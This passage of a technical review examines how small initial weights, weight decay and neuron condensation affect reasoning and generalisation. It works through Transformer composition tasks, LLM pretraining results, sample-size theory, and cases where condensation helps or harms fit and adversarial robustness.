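The network has to store less at each stage. There are more than a thousand combinations of a familiar pair and a number, but only 14 familiar pairs. Ignoring order leaves nine pairs, and a network that has learned the individual functions needs only four rules.

An earlier version of the task makes the wrong answers more informative. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) numbered the functions 1 to 4 and trained models on every pair except (4, 3). For (3, 4), they taught a false rule, x − 6 instead of x − 10. When tested on (4, 3), a model that treats the two orders as the same pair should answer x − 6, and one that combines the individual functions should answer x − 10. Models with small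 initial weights tended to answer x − 10, and those with larger ones x − 6. Deep models with still larger initial weights failed even on pairs they had been trained on.

The two kinds of model also routed information differently. In models that output x − 6, the first attention layer combined the two function symbols, and the second combined the result with the number. In models that output x − 10, the first layer passed the number to each function symbol separately, and the second combined the results.

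For each random seed, Zhang and colleagues trained the model at nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers, then averaged these over three seeds. Their map therefore shows the accuracy possible at each initial scale when the learning rate is well chosen, and a typical single run may do worse. The trend was similar in GPT-2, a standard language-model architecture, over four runs per setting.

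### Condensation in the query matrix

Xu and colleagues compare the first layer's query weights at g = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to connect these patterns with condensation. The groups in the heatmaps become more distinct as g rises. The overview describes this as a strong correlation between condensation and reasoning ability. It suggests that a network biased towards condensation fits the data as simply as possible, which here means learning the four functions.

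Three heatmaps are weak evidence for a correlation, and the query matrix is an awkward place to look for condensation. Each of its "neurons" computes one component of the query vector, with no activation function. Attention uses the queries only through their dot products with the keys, so rotating both by the same angle leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but can change the heatmap. For example, if two query components have perpendicular weight vectors of lengths 10 and 1, their cosine similarity is 0. Rotating by 45° raises it to 99/101, or about 0.98, while the stable rank stays at 1.01. Blocks in a query heatmap therefore suggest that a few input directions dominate, meaning the matrix has low rank, but they do not imply that a layer of nonlinear neurons has become narrower.

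Some parts of these models do not condense. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual numbers and symbols, kept different directions even when the initial weights were small. This makes sense because the model has to tell the numbers apart. The embeddings did become simpler in another way, as they came to be arranged in numerical order.

### Adding weight decay

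Xu and colleagues make a cleaner comparison on the same task in their weight-decay paper. All pairs follow the correct rules, and both (3, 4) and (4, 3) are left out. They trained a two-layer Transformer twice from the same initial weights on the same data, once without weight decay and once with a coefficient of 0.8. The exponent g was 0.48, close to the usual scale.

With weight decay, the query and key matrices shrank, and their rows had formed clear groups in both layers by epoch 300 of 400. Each row has 400 components, so two random rows would typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.05. The model with weight decay was also far more accurate on the missing pairs.

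Only the weight decay differed between these two runs, so it must have caused both changes, but one change may not have caused the other. Weight decay acted on every trainable weight, including the embeddings and the output layer, and it may have improved accuracy simply by penalising the weights needed to store memorised answers. The three-stage analysis in the same paper covers only two-layer ReLU networks, so it can't show whether one change caused the other here.

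### A test by another researcher

All the Transformer studies above come from one research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Ali (2026), at Columbia University, tested similar ideas with more repetitions in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*. The functions in this version are eight random permutations of 16 symbols, which form 64 ordered pairs. Training uses 45 of these pairs, and testing uses the other 19.

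Ali gives the initial scale as a multiple of the usual standard deviation, 1/√n, so a larger value means larger weights. For a layer with 64 inputs, multiples of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 correspond to g values of about 0.67, 0.55 and 0.48. The smallest weights in this comparison are only about half the usual size.

Without weight decay, accuracy on the unseen pairs was between 13% and 17% at every initial scale, so reducing the initial weights was not enough within this range. The best result in the grid, 90%, came from a multiplier of 0.8 and moderate weight decay. Ali then ran 12 seeds at each of several scales, with weight decay switched on for part of training. At a multiplier of 1.1, all 12 runs reached at least 84%, and the average was 97%. At 0.5, only 8 of the 12 exceeded 50%, and the average was 64%. Smaller initial weights thus made success less reliable, the opposite of the trend in the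 Shanghai experiments. Both results can be right, since the tasks, models and amounts of weight decay all differ, but together they show that smaller initial weights are not always better.

Ali also measured condensation after 20% of training, in 40 runs with a multiplier of 0.8, using the participation ratio of the value matrices. This ratio is the square of the sum of the singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. It ranges from 1, when one direction dominates completely, to 64, when all directions are equally strong.

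| Weight decay | Participation ratio at 20% of training | Final accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 14% |
| 0.0003 | 38.2 | 68% |
| 0.001 | 32.5 | 93% |
| 0.003 | 25.6 | 28% |
| 0.01 | 21.6 | 11% |

The models generalised best at an intermediate value. Over all 40 runs, the rank correlation between the participation ratio and accuracy was only 0.25, so runs with fewer dominant directions did slightly worse on average. Like stable rank, the participation ratio does not measure grouping, so the value matrices might have formed groups that it did not detect. Weight decay also differed between the rows of the table and may have affected accuracy in other ways. Even so, the results are evidence against the view that a more condensed Transformer always reasons better.

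The timing of weight decay mattered too. When Ali applied it only from step 5,000 to step 10,000 of 20,000, accuracy was 93%, about the same as with weaker weight decay throughout. Applying it only for the first 5,000 steps gave 15%. Ali concludes that weight decay has no effect at the very start, because the network has not yet begun to favour memorising or reasoning. This cannot fully explain the result, because starting the 5,000-step window just 400 steps later raised accuracy to 93%, although the two windows share 4,600 steps. Either weight decay in the first 400 steps did harm, or applying it from step 5,000 to step 5,400 made the difference.

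### Why small weights might slow memorising

In *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) offer an explanation that does not depend on neurons forming groups. They trained a two-layer Transformer on two kinds of task at once. For the symbols 11 to 20, the answer was the sum of two symbols plus a number between 21 and 120. For the symbols 1 to 10, each combination of two symbols and a number had its own random answer, which the model could only memorise.

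At g = 0.3, the model learned the sums and the random answers at nearly the same speed, and its loss on unseen sums hardly changed. At g = 0.8, it learned the sums much faster than the random answers, and its loss on unseen sums fell.

The explanation concerns the embeddings. In a simplified network with tiny weights, the embedding of a symbol s changes at the rate

r(P − u)M,

where r is how often s occurs, P is the distribution of correct answers over all examples that contain s, u is the uniform distribution over all possible answers, and M is a matrix that is the same for every symbol. Two symbols with the same distribution of answers therefore receive the same push, apart from differences in how often they occur.

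The answers for every memorising symbol are random numbers from 21 to 120, so these symbols have nearly the same answer distribution. Their embeddings move together, and the network cannot distinguish them. The adding symbols have different distributions, with answers from 43 to 151 for the symbol 11 and from 52 to 160 for the symbol 20. Their embeddings soon separate, though neighbouring symbols remain the most similar. In the simplified network, the embeddings of the memorising symbols were still very similar after 900 epochs.

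In this account, small initial weights favour reasoning partly because they make memorising harder. Yao and colleagues note that the embeddings reach a low-rank state without condensing. Xu and colleagues' overview cites the analysis as further support for the link between condensation and reasoning. The analysis supports a link between small initial weights and reasoning, but the mechanism it identifies involves the embeddings rather than the grouping of neurons.

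Yao and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained GPT-2 from small initial weights on a mixture of PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic questions with worked answers, and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The loss fell much faster on PrOntoQA. This is weaker evidence than the result from the controlled task, because PrOntoQA's formulaic sentences are probably easier to predict whether or not the model reasons.

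The 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues also tested models on tasks other than arithmetic. Models with small initial weights and strong weight decay did better than models with large initial weights and weak weight decay on PrOntoQA and on SCAN and COGS, two tests of whether a model can interpret new combinations of familiar words. With 20,000 training examples from COGS, both kinds of model were more than 99% accurate on familiar sentence types, but the first kind was clearly more accurate on new ones. In all three tests, the researchers changed the initial scale and the weight decay together, so the improvement could come from either. Ali tried a small Transformer on a different part of SCAN, using a single initial scale, and it gave no fully correct answers under any of the weight decay schedules.

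### Pretraining language models

All these models are tiny by the standards of language modelling. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) pretrained Transformers with 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages, encyclopedia articles, code and mathematics. They compared g = 0.5, which is close to common practice, with g = 1. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, the initial standard deviation is 0.022 when g = 0.5 and 0.0005 when g = 1, about 45 times smaller.

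Smaller initial weights gave a lower validation loss at every model size, but the advantage shrank from about 0.05 in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so these differences mean that the probability is higher by about 5% and 0.3% in relative terms. On this evidence alone, the initial scale would hardly matter for large models.

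Hang and colleagues traced the shrinking advantage to two parts of the architecture. One is RMSNorm, a step that rescales the vector entering each layer to a standard size. It divides the vector by √(s + ε), where s is the mean of its squared components and ε is a small constant to prevent division by zero. With 2,048 components and g = 1, s starts at about 0.00000024, but the usual ε is 0.00001, about 42 times larger. This makes the divisor too large, so the rescaled components have a typical size of 0.15 instead of 1. With g = 0.5, s is about 0.0005 and the typical size is 0.99. Reducing ε to 10⁻¹² lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.038 at g = 1, but by only 0.001 at g = 0.5.

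The other obstacle is the attention sink: language models tend to direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. On average, the share of attention on this token was about 0.11 higher at g = 1. Hang and colleagues added gates that multiply the output of each attention head by a number between 0 and 1, so that a head's output can be reduced when it isn't useful. With the smaller ε already in use, the gates reduced the loss by about 0.047 at g = 1 and 0.004 at g = 0.5.

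These differences add up to an advantage of about 0.08 for the smaller weights at 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.003 before the changes. Hang and colleagues estimate that this equals the benefit of making the model about 79% larger. They found the same pattern in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

### Benchmark results

The 1.5-billion-parameter models with both changes had the following scores, in percent:

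| Benchmark | Content | g = 0.5 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | factual questions | 8.80 | 13.00 |
| ARC-C | school science | 27.28 | 29.01 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 25.32 | 27.11 |
| HellaSwag | choosing the likeliest continuation | 38.74 | 43.38 |
| SocialIQA | everyday social situations | 40.17 | 40.22 |
| BBH | varied reasoning problems | 28.18 | 29.50 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics word problems | 2.70 | 7.60 |
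| MATH500 | competition mathematics | 6.00 | 10.00 |
| Average | | 22.15 | 24.98 |

The model with smaller initial weights did better on every benchmark, but many of the scores are low. Random guessing on MMLU, which offers four choices per question, would average about 25%. On MATH500, the model with smaller initial weights solved 50 of the 500 problems, compared with 30 for the other model.

The table only partly supports Hang and colleagues' conclusion that the gains are largest on tasks that demand reasoning. Scores rose most on GSM8K, by 4.9 points, but they also rose by 4.2 points on TriviaQA, which mainly tests recall of facts, and by just 1.3 on BBH, a reasoning benchmark. If small initial weights favoured reasoning over memorising, as in the small composition models, recall of facts should not have improved so much. The scores look more like those of a generally better language model.

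An analysis of individual tokens leaves the same question open. Over four billion validation tokens, most predictions changed little or became slightly worse, while a minority improved a lot. The gains were greatest on fairly difficult tokens, such as the steps of a short derivation about a quadratic function, and smaller on the very hardest. But almost any improvement to a language model should help most on fairly difficult tokens, because easy tokens already have a probability near 1 and nobody can predict the most random ones. A comparison with a larger g = 0.5 model that had the same overall loss would show whether small initial weights improve reasoning in particular.

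The comparison may also depend on the learning rate. Hang and colleagues list one peak learning rate for each model size, 0.0002 for the largest. A typical step of AdamW, the version of Adam they used, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate. For the largest model, that is about 1% of the initial standard deviation at g = 0.5 but 41% at g = 1, so the best learning rate could differ between the two values of g. Repeating the comparison with the rate tuned separately for each value and with several random seeds would be useful.

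### Weights that are too small

Reducing the initial weights beyond g = 1 made the loss worse again. Hang and colleagues attribute this to the Transformer's design, in which each layer adds an update to a token's embedding. If the weights are too small, these updates are negligible and the network starts out returning its input almost unchanged.

The balance between the two can be estimated. With d components and initial weights of size d^(−g), the embedding has a length of about d^(1/2−g). RMSNorm rescales it to a length of √d, whatever g is. A feed-forward layer then multiplies it by two weight matrices, each of which changes its length by a factor of about d^(1/2−g). The update therefore has a length of about d^(3/2−2g), and dividing this by the length of the embedding gives

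size of updates / size of embedding ≈ d^(1−g).

For d = 2,048, the ratio is 45 at g = 0.5, 1 at g = 1 and 0.22 at g = 1.2. The ratios measured in the models followed this formula. Loss was lowest at g = 1, where the updates and the embedding are equally large.

The best initial scale may be the one that balances the updates with the embedding, with condensation as a side effect. The initial scale also affects the attention sink, the normalisation and the relative size of each training step. Any of these could contribute to the better scores, so the experiments show that initial scale affects the scores, but not that condensation does. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the initial scale fixed and adding a penalty that prevents the weight vectors from aligning.

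### A temporary phase

Hang and colleagues tracked the weight matrices throughout pretraining. At g = 1, heatmaps of the first layer showed rows grouped into a few distinct blocks early in training that gradually faded. The stable rank began high, because the weights were random, then dropped steeply and climbed again. At g = 0.5, no early blocks appeared, and the stable rank started high and declined slowly.

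The rise after the initial drop resembles the growing number of groups in small networks. But the two-layer networks still had few groups at the end because a few neurons could represent their targets. Predicting text presumably requires far more features, and the language models kept adding directions. Their early condensation is therefore not evidence that the finished models have a small effective width or that merging neurons could shrink them. Hang and colleagues suggest that passing through a simple stage leads the model to learn general rules before exceptions. The order of events fits this idea, but they did not test whether the simple stage is necessary for the better results.

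The heatmaps also do not show how far the feed-forward neurons themselves condensed, because they cover only the query matrix and the down-projection, which carries the output of these neurons back to the rest of the network. The neurons' input weights are in other matrices. Hang and colleagues report the stable rank of one of these, the up-projection, but stable rank does not reveal groups of neurons with matching weights. Each neuron in these models also has two input-weight vectors. It passes the response of one through an activation function and multiplies the result by the response of the other. In general, two neurons can be merged exactly only if both of their vectors match in direction, so measuring the effective width would require comparing neurons on both vectors together.

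## Does condensation help generalisation?

Condensation biases training towards functions that a few neurons could compute. If the target is such a function, the network may need fewer examples to find it and fit less of the random error in the labels. But if the target needs weight directions that the neurons have already moved away from, adding more neurons may not help.

### Counting examples in the best case

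A linear model with M independent features needs M noise-free examples to determine its coefficients, because each example supplies one equation. By the same count, a layer of 1,000 neurons with two inputs and no biases would need 3,000 examples, one for each weight. *Optimistic Estimate Uncovers the Potential of Nonlinear Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a nonlinear network can need far fewer if the target is simple.

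The optimistic sample size is the number of examples needed in a best case, where training starts very close to a weight setting that already computes the target. Near this setting, the network's output is approximately the target plus a weighted sum of the output's derivatives with respect to each weight. Each derivative is a function of the input, so training is approximately fitting a linear model with these functions as its features. If only R of them are linearly independent, R suitable examples are enough to determine the function, and R is called the model rank at that setting. Many settings can compute the same target, and the optimistic sample size is the lowest model rank among them.

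Suppose the target is 2tanh(x₁ + x₂) and the network has two tanh neurons, with six weights in total. For a neuron with output weight a and input weights w, the derivatives are tanh(w·x), a·tanh′(w·x)x₁ and a·tanh′(w·x)x₂. Let T stand for tanh(x₁ + x₂) and S for tanh′(x₁ + x₂). Here are two of the settings that compute the target:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Derivatives | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
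| input (1, 1), output 1 | input (1, 1), output 1 | T, Sx₁, Sx₂, and the same three again | 3 |
| input (1, 1), output 2 | input (1, −1), output 0 | T, 2Sx₁, 2Sx₂, tanh(x₁ − x₂), 0, 0 | 4 |

No parameter setting that computes this target has a rank below 3, so the optimistic sample size is 3. With 1,000 neurons, the rank is still 3 if they all have input weights (1, 1). But if one neuron computes the target and the other 999 have zero output weights and unrelated directions, each of those adds a new function and the rank is 1,002. Both networks compute the same function, but the condensed one needs far fewer examples in the best case.

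For two-layer tanh networks with d inputs and no biases, the optimistic sample size is k(d + 1), where k is the smallest number of neurons that can compute the target. A three-neuron target with ten inputs therefore needs 33 examples, whether the network has 3 neurons or 3,000.

In *Local Linear Recovery Guarantee of Deep Neural Networks at Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned this estimate into a formal guarantee. This guarantee holds for almost every choice of inputs when the activation function is smooth, as tanh is. For deeper networks, they proved an upper limit equal to the number of weights in any narrower network of the same depth that can compute the target. They did this by embedding narrow networks in wide ones, since splitting a neuron into copies adds no new derivative functions.

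In this best case, extra neurons don't increase the number of examples needed, but extra connections do. For a target that one 3 × 3 convolutional filter can compute on a 28 × 28 pixel image, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a convolutional network needs 685 examples. The number rises to 6,760 if the filter's weights can differ between positions, and to 530,660 if every neuron is connected to every pixel.

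### Why training can miss the best case

Starting training near the right answer requires already knowing it. From ordinary initial weights, training may get stuck at a local minimum or a saddle, or it may fit the examples exactly but compute the wrong function. In the example with 1,000 neurons and three training examples, the settings that fit the data form a set of about 2,997 dimensions. Those that compute the target have at most 1,998 dimensions, so almost every exact fit computes some other function. Training can therefore find the target reliably only if something about it favours the settings that compute the target.

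Even close to the right answer, the estimate relies on a linear approximation. When two neurons with the same input weights move apart in opposite directions, their first-order effects cancel, as in the earlier example of a split neuron. A second-order change remains, which counting derivatives leaves out. With only three examples, small adjustments to the other weights can cancel this change on those examples but not on other inputs. Training that starts at a small distance ε from the condensed setting therefore ends with a very small but nonzero error, of order ε².

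*Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) calculates how many examples are enough to rule out these near misses. The paper illustrates this with a network that has two inputs and two neurons with an exponential activation function, fitted to a one-neuron target. Five examples are enough near settings where both neurons share the target's direction, and four are enough near settings where one neuron has zero output weight. The network has six weights, so both numbers are still below the linear count.

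For m neurons with r different input-weight vectors, d inputs and a target that needs k neurons, the number of examples needed is r + (m + k − r)d. With 1,000 neurons, two inputs and a one-neuron target, this gives 2,001 examples if all neurons share one vector and 1,002 if they all differ. Both numbers grow with the width, and the condensed setting now needs more examples. The claim that width does not matter therefore applies to recovering the target approximately, when training starts near it. The theorem excludes tanh itself but covers almost any version of it shifted sideways.

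In experiments, networks came closer to the optimistic estimate than these results suggest. Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained tanh networks of many widths on a target function with five inputs that three neurons can compute. Those three neurons have 21 weights, counting biases. Over a wide range of widths, the networks needed close to the optimistic number of examples, which was often far smaller than their number of weights. But the researchers finely tuned the training settings for each experiment, so the results show what these networks can achieve, and an untuned run could need many more examples.

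The scale of the initial weights was one of the settings that mattered. In a related problem, Zhang and colleagues trained the product of two 4 × 4 matrices to fill in the missing entries of a third. If the target matrix has rank 1, the optimistic sample size is 7 of its 16 entries. Training from small initial weights succeeded with seven entries, while training from large ones needed many more. This problem involves low rank and has no neurons that could condense. Zhang and colleagues consider condensation closely related to the success of the neural networks but leave its exact role to future work.

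A simple fit can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network trained on n examples tends towards a fit whose optimistic sample size is at most n. If there are too few examples to determine a three-neuron target, the network may instead learn a function that one or two neurons can compute, which would fit the training data perfectly but predict poorly on new data.

### Three points that a wide network cannot fit

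Condensation can also prevent a network from fitting its training data at all. In their 2024 paper on early alignment, Boursier and Flammarion proved this for a family of datasets with three points. One member of the family has a single input and a bias, points at x = −0.9, 0 and 0.9, and labels 1, 0.1 and 1. These labels form a V, which two ReLU neurons can fit:

f(x) = ReLU(1.056x + 0.05) + ReLU(−1.056x + 0.05).

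When a wide ReLU layer is trained from very small weights, every neuron that has a positive output weight and is active on at least one point turns, during early alignment, towards the average of the inputs weighted by their labels. With a 1 appended for the bias, the inputs are (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1), and this average is (0, 0.7). A neuron in this direction has a positive bias and no weight on x, so it gives the same output at all three points. Fitting the V requires neurons that point about 87° to either side of this direction.

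The aligned neurons then grow together until their combined output is 0.7, the least-squares line for these points. The output is 0.3 too low at each outer point and 0.6 too high in the middle, so half the mean squared error is 0.09. On a least-squares line, the errors sum to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by x. The gradient for the whole group is therefore zero, and the group stops changing.

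A new group could still lower the loss. For example, a neuron with a positive output weight that is active only at x = −0.9 could raise the output there. But every neuron with a positive output weight has either joined the existing group or is permanently inactive on all three points.

Neurons with negative output weights cannot help either. Lowering the output only at x = 0 would reduce the loss, but a ReLU neuron is active everywhere on one side of its kink, so any neuron active at 0 is also active on at least one outer point. When the weights are small, such a neuron increases the loss at the outer points by at least as much as it reduces the loss at 0. These neurons therefore stay small or end up with no effect on the fit.

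The theorem holds for any width, including the infinite-width limit, if the initial scale is below a threshold that depends only on the data. In general, the group has to turn as it grows towards the least-squares line. Most of the proof shows that the group's neurons stay together while they turn and that no other neuron grows in the meantime.

The failure depends on details of the training setup. The proof again assumes that output weights start large enough to keep their sign. Without this condition, some output weights change sign during alignment, so neurons with positive output weights still cover all directions, and training reaches a perfect fit on these three points. A "leaky" ReLU, which has a small slope where an ordinary ReLU is flat, can also prevent the failure in a sufficiently wide network, because its neurons are never completely inactive. But neither change always works.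 In another experiment, Boursier and Flammarion used initial weights that did not meet the condition, and the network still ended up equivalent to five neurons on data that needed eight.

More measurements at the same three points would not help. Suppose a researcher measures each point 1,000 times, with some noise, and the labels average 1, 0.1 and 1. With squared error, the gradient depends only on the average label at each point, so training would still end with a flat line at 0.7, despite overwhelming evidence for a V.

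With only one measurement of each point, the flat line is less obviously a bad prediction. The true function might be constant, and the low label in the middle might be noise. In that case, a network that fitted the V would make worse predictions than one that stopped at 0.7.

### When failing to fit helps

In their 2025 paper on simplicity bias, Boursier and Flammarion proved that the same kind of failure can improve predictions. Their theorem, introduced earlier, concerns noisy linear labels, y = β·x + noise, where x has d components. With small initial weights and enough examples (a multiple of d³ log d), a ReLU network of any width converges with high probability to

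f(x) = ReLU(β₊·x) − ReLU(−β₋·x).

Here β₊ is the least-squares fit to the examples for which β·x is positive, and β₋ is the fit to the rest. As n grows, both approach β, and since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the network's function approaches β·x. A very wide network could fit every noisy label exactly, but training never reaches such a fit because each active neuron's input weights point in one of two nearly opposite directions.

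This helps because the noise in the training labels is unrelated to the noise in new ones. A model that copies the label of the nearest training example has about twice the smallest possible test error, even with unlimited data, because the noise in the copied label adds to the noise in the new one. The extra error of a least-squares fit is proportional to d/n, so it shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. With d = 5, n = 5,000 and a noise variance of 0.09, it is about 0.00009.

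The factor d³ comes from the first phase of training. In this setting, the sampling error in the vector D(w) that steers small neurons is at most of order d√(log n/n). For all neurons to stay active on the right examples, this error must be smaller than about 1/√d, which requires n to be larger than about d³ log n.

The theorem's assumptions are restrictive:

- The target is linear, and x and −x are equally likely as inputs.
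- No input is close to perpendicular to β. This keeps all the neurons in a group active on the same examples, but it rules out even Gaussian inputs.
- The components of x are almost uncorrelated and have nearly equal variances.
- Each output weight starts at least twice as large as the neuron's input-weight vector.

Boursier and Flammarion dropped some of these conditions in the 10,000-neuron experiment described earlier, which used five-dimensional Gaussian inputs and ordinary Gaussian initial weights. With 500 examples, only 31% of the neurons were closely aligned with the least-squares direction. The network fitted all the noisy labels, and its test error was much higher than the least-squares fit's. From about 3,000 examples, the network no longer fitted the noise, and its test error was close to the noise level. With 5,000 examples, 91% of the neurons were closely aligned.

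The results did not match the theorem exactly. A few neurons were still unaligned after the first phase, and some of them later grew to fit individual examples, which raised the test error slightly above that of the least-squares fit.

Large training steps are another possible explanation. Boursier and Flammarion cite a 2024 argument by Qiao and colleagues that, for data with one input variable, gradient descent with large steps cannot settle at an exact fit when there are many examples. Boursier and Flammarion tested this explanation on a network trained on 8,000 examples, which had a training error of about 0.082. They trained it for four million more steps while reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to about 0.00000001, and the error settled just above 0.0815. If large steps had been the obstacle, the error should have kept falling. This network had instead reached a point where the gradient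 was essentially zero, though large steps could still be the obstacle in other networks.

Further experiments show how far the effect extends:

| Change to the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten input components instead of five | stops fitting all labels at about 10,000 examples; close to least squares only at about 80,000 |
| Target is the average of five ReLU neurons | stops fitting all labels at about 2,000 examples; training and test errors both near the noise level at about 17,000 |
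| GELU activation | already fails to fit all labels with 500 examples |
| GELU activation and Adam | much the same as with GELU alone |

The GELU result is surprising because theory predicts that an infinitely wide network with a smooth activation function fits its data. Evidently 10,000 neurons were too few for that prediction to apply. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that GELU makes noise harder to fit because it is nearly linear for small weights.

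The first row of the table is less encouraging, because doubling the number of inputs raised the number of examples needed to match least squares from about 3,000 to about 80,000. That is a factor of 27, while the theorem's d³ log d would give about 11. Even if the number grew only as d³, it would reach 24 million for 100 inputs. Boursier and Flammarion note that diffusion models, which generate images, seem to switch from memorising to generalising with relatively less data, but nobody has shown that early alignment is the cause.

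A linear target is also an easy case for condensation. Anyone who knew that the target was linear could use least squares instead of a network. The result shows that, with enough data, a network with thousands of unnecessary neurons can do almost as well as least squares even when the target isn't known in advance to be linear.

### Sensitivity to small input changes

A network that predicts well on ordinary test data may still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, in a carefully chosen direction, to make the network give the wrong answer. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied two-layer ReLU networks trained to sort clustered data into two classes, where the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular. They proved that gradient flow leads to networks that generalise well but are vulnerable to adversarial examples,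 even though robust networks that fit the same data exist.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) traced a similar weakness to the neurons' input weights, which in their setting each become an average of many cluster centres instead of matching a single one. Early alignment gives some idea of why, since small neurons trained on perpendicular inputs turn towards sums of examples, as described earlier.

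Suppose there are 100 clusters whose centres are perpendicular vectors of length 1, with 50 clusters in each class. Let p be the sum of the positive centres and q the sum of the negative ones. A layer that has condensed onto these two directions can compute

f(x) = ReLU(p·x) − ReLU(q·x),

which is 1 at every positive centre and −1 at every negative one. Now start at a positive centre and move a distance of 0.1 in the direction of q − p. This lowers p·x by 0.5 and raises q·x by 0.5, so the output falls from 1 to 0, and any larger step gives the wrong class. The centres themselves are 1.41 apart. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, a random change of length 0.1 would alter the output by only about 0.01, so ordinary test data would not reveal the problem.

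A more robust network has one neuron for each centre c, computing ReLU(c·x − 0.5) with an output weight of 2 or −2. It gives the same outputs at the centres, but an input must move at least 0.5 from any centre before the answer changes. This network has 100 different neurons and the fragile one has two, so for these data the solution with the smallest effective width is the less robust of the two.

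This weakness can be avoided, at least in these settings. Li and colleagues proved that if the labels identify the individual clusters rather than just the two classes, training learns the separate centres and gives a robust classifier. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two-class labels but replaced ReLU with a polynomial version of it. They proved that gradient flow then finds an accurate and robust network on similar data.

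The robust network could be condensed too. A layer of 10,000 neurons might form 100 groups, one for each centre. So the weakness comes from having too few groups, each of which has to combine many features, and not from neurons sharing directions as such.

### What decides between help and harm

The three-point example shows how much noise it takes for a simpler fit to be better. Suppose the true values are 1, 0.1 and 1, and a researcher measures each point r times with noise of variance s². A model that fits the average label at each point has an expected squared error of s²/r. The least-squares line has only two coefficients, so noise contributes less to its error, (2/3)s²/r. But a line cannot fit the V, which adds 0.18 to the error, so the line is better only if s² is greater than 0.54r. With one measurement per point, the noise must have a standard deviation above 0.73, nearly as large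 as the depth of the V. With ten, the standard deviation must be above 2.3.

So a network confined to few directions does well when the labels are noisy and the data are scarce, or when the target is that simple. Confining it to two opposite directions adds no error on a linear target, however much data there is. On the V, it adds error that more data can't remove, and this becomes the main source of error once there is enough data to average out the noise.

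Few real targets are as simple as a line, so it also matters whether new groups of neurons can form later in training. Networks learned the five-ReLU target, which needs more directions than the linear one, but they needed more data to do so. The language models discussed earlier did better with small initial weights, but their early condensation faded as they added directions during training. Permanent condensation might well have limited what they could learn.

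But the ability to form new groups also lets a network fit noise. In the 500-example run with the linear target, many neurons kept or developed separate directions, which helped the network fit errors in the labels. Weight decay can partly reverse this, as in the earlier run where scattered neurons gathered into groups and the test error fell long after the network had fitted its data.

Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an initial scale between the two extremes may be best in practice, with weights small enough for neurons to share directions but large enough for some neurons to remain available. They add that training at such scales is even harder to analyse than at the extremes. Similarly, Ali's small Transformers were most accurate on unseen pairs with moderate weight decay. The best setting presumably depends on how many directions the target needs and how noisy the labels are, which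 are both usually unknown before training.
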